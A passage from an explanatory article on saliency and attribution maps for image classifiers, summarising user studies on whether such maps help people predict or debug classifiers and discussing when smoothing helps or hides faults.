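A map could also be useful by helping someone predict what a classifier will do or notice that it is wrong. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen tested this in *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores* (2021). People used maps to decide whether to accept a classifier's answers. The maps, which included two smooth kinds, Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations, were no more useful than similar photographs from the training set. On dog breeds, people with maps did worse than the classifier alone. Automatic scores of map quality poorly predicted how much a map helped.

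Colin, Fel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about such scores the same year in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, a study with 1,150 participants. Participants saw a classifier's answers with maps, then predicted its answers on new images. How much the maps helped varied widely between tasks.

Maps have not been reliable for spotting faulty classifiers either. In a user study in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), people failed to identify defective networks from the maps and relied mainly on the predicted labels. In the more recent 65-person study of retrained networks, cleaner maps raised people's trust, but the study did not measure whether people could predict the classifier's mistakes.

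A clear picture can mislead, and the edge detector in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* suggests why. Its output looks strikingly like some attribution maps and often highlights plausible features, even though it uses no classifier. A viewer who expects the classifier to use a bird's outline will find that outline in the edge detector's output.

### What the map is for

Someone looking for a fault in one network should stay close to the raw gradient, as *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* recommends. A smoothed copy can help show where to look, but a fine pattern that disappears under smoothing may be the fault itself. The best check is to change the suspected pixels and run the classifier again, as Fong and Vedaldi did when they blurred the spoon by hand.

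When the goal is to locate an object, its true position is visible in the photograph, so one can choose the method and the amount of smoothing by measuring errors. Smoothing often helps with this task. SmoothGrad, for example, had higher overlap on all six networks. It doesn't matter for this purpose whether the classifier used the whole object or only its eyes.

Stability matters more when researchers use maps to learn about the data, such as which region of an eye photograph is related to anaemia, so averaging over noisy copies of the image or several trained networks is useful. Researchers should also repeat the analysis with shuffled diagnoses, because a map that stays the same after shuffling cannot be showing a link between the image and the disease. Even a stable map that passes this check can mislead if all the networks learned the same shortcut, such as a mark that one clinic's camera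 leaves on photographs.
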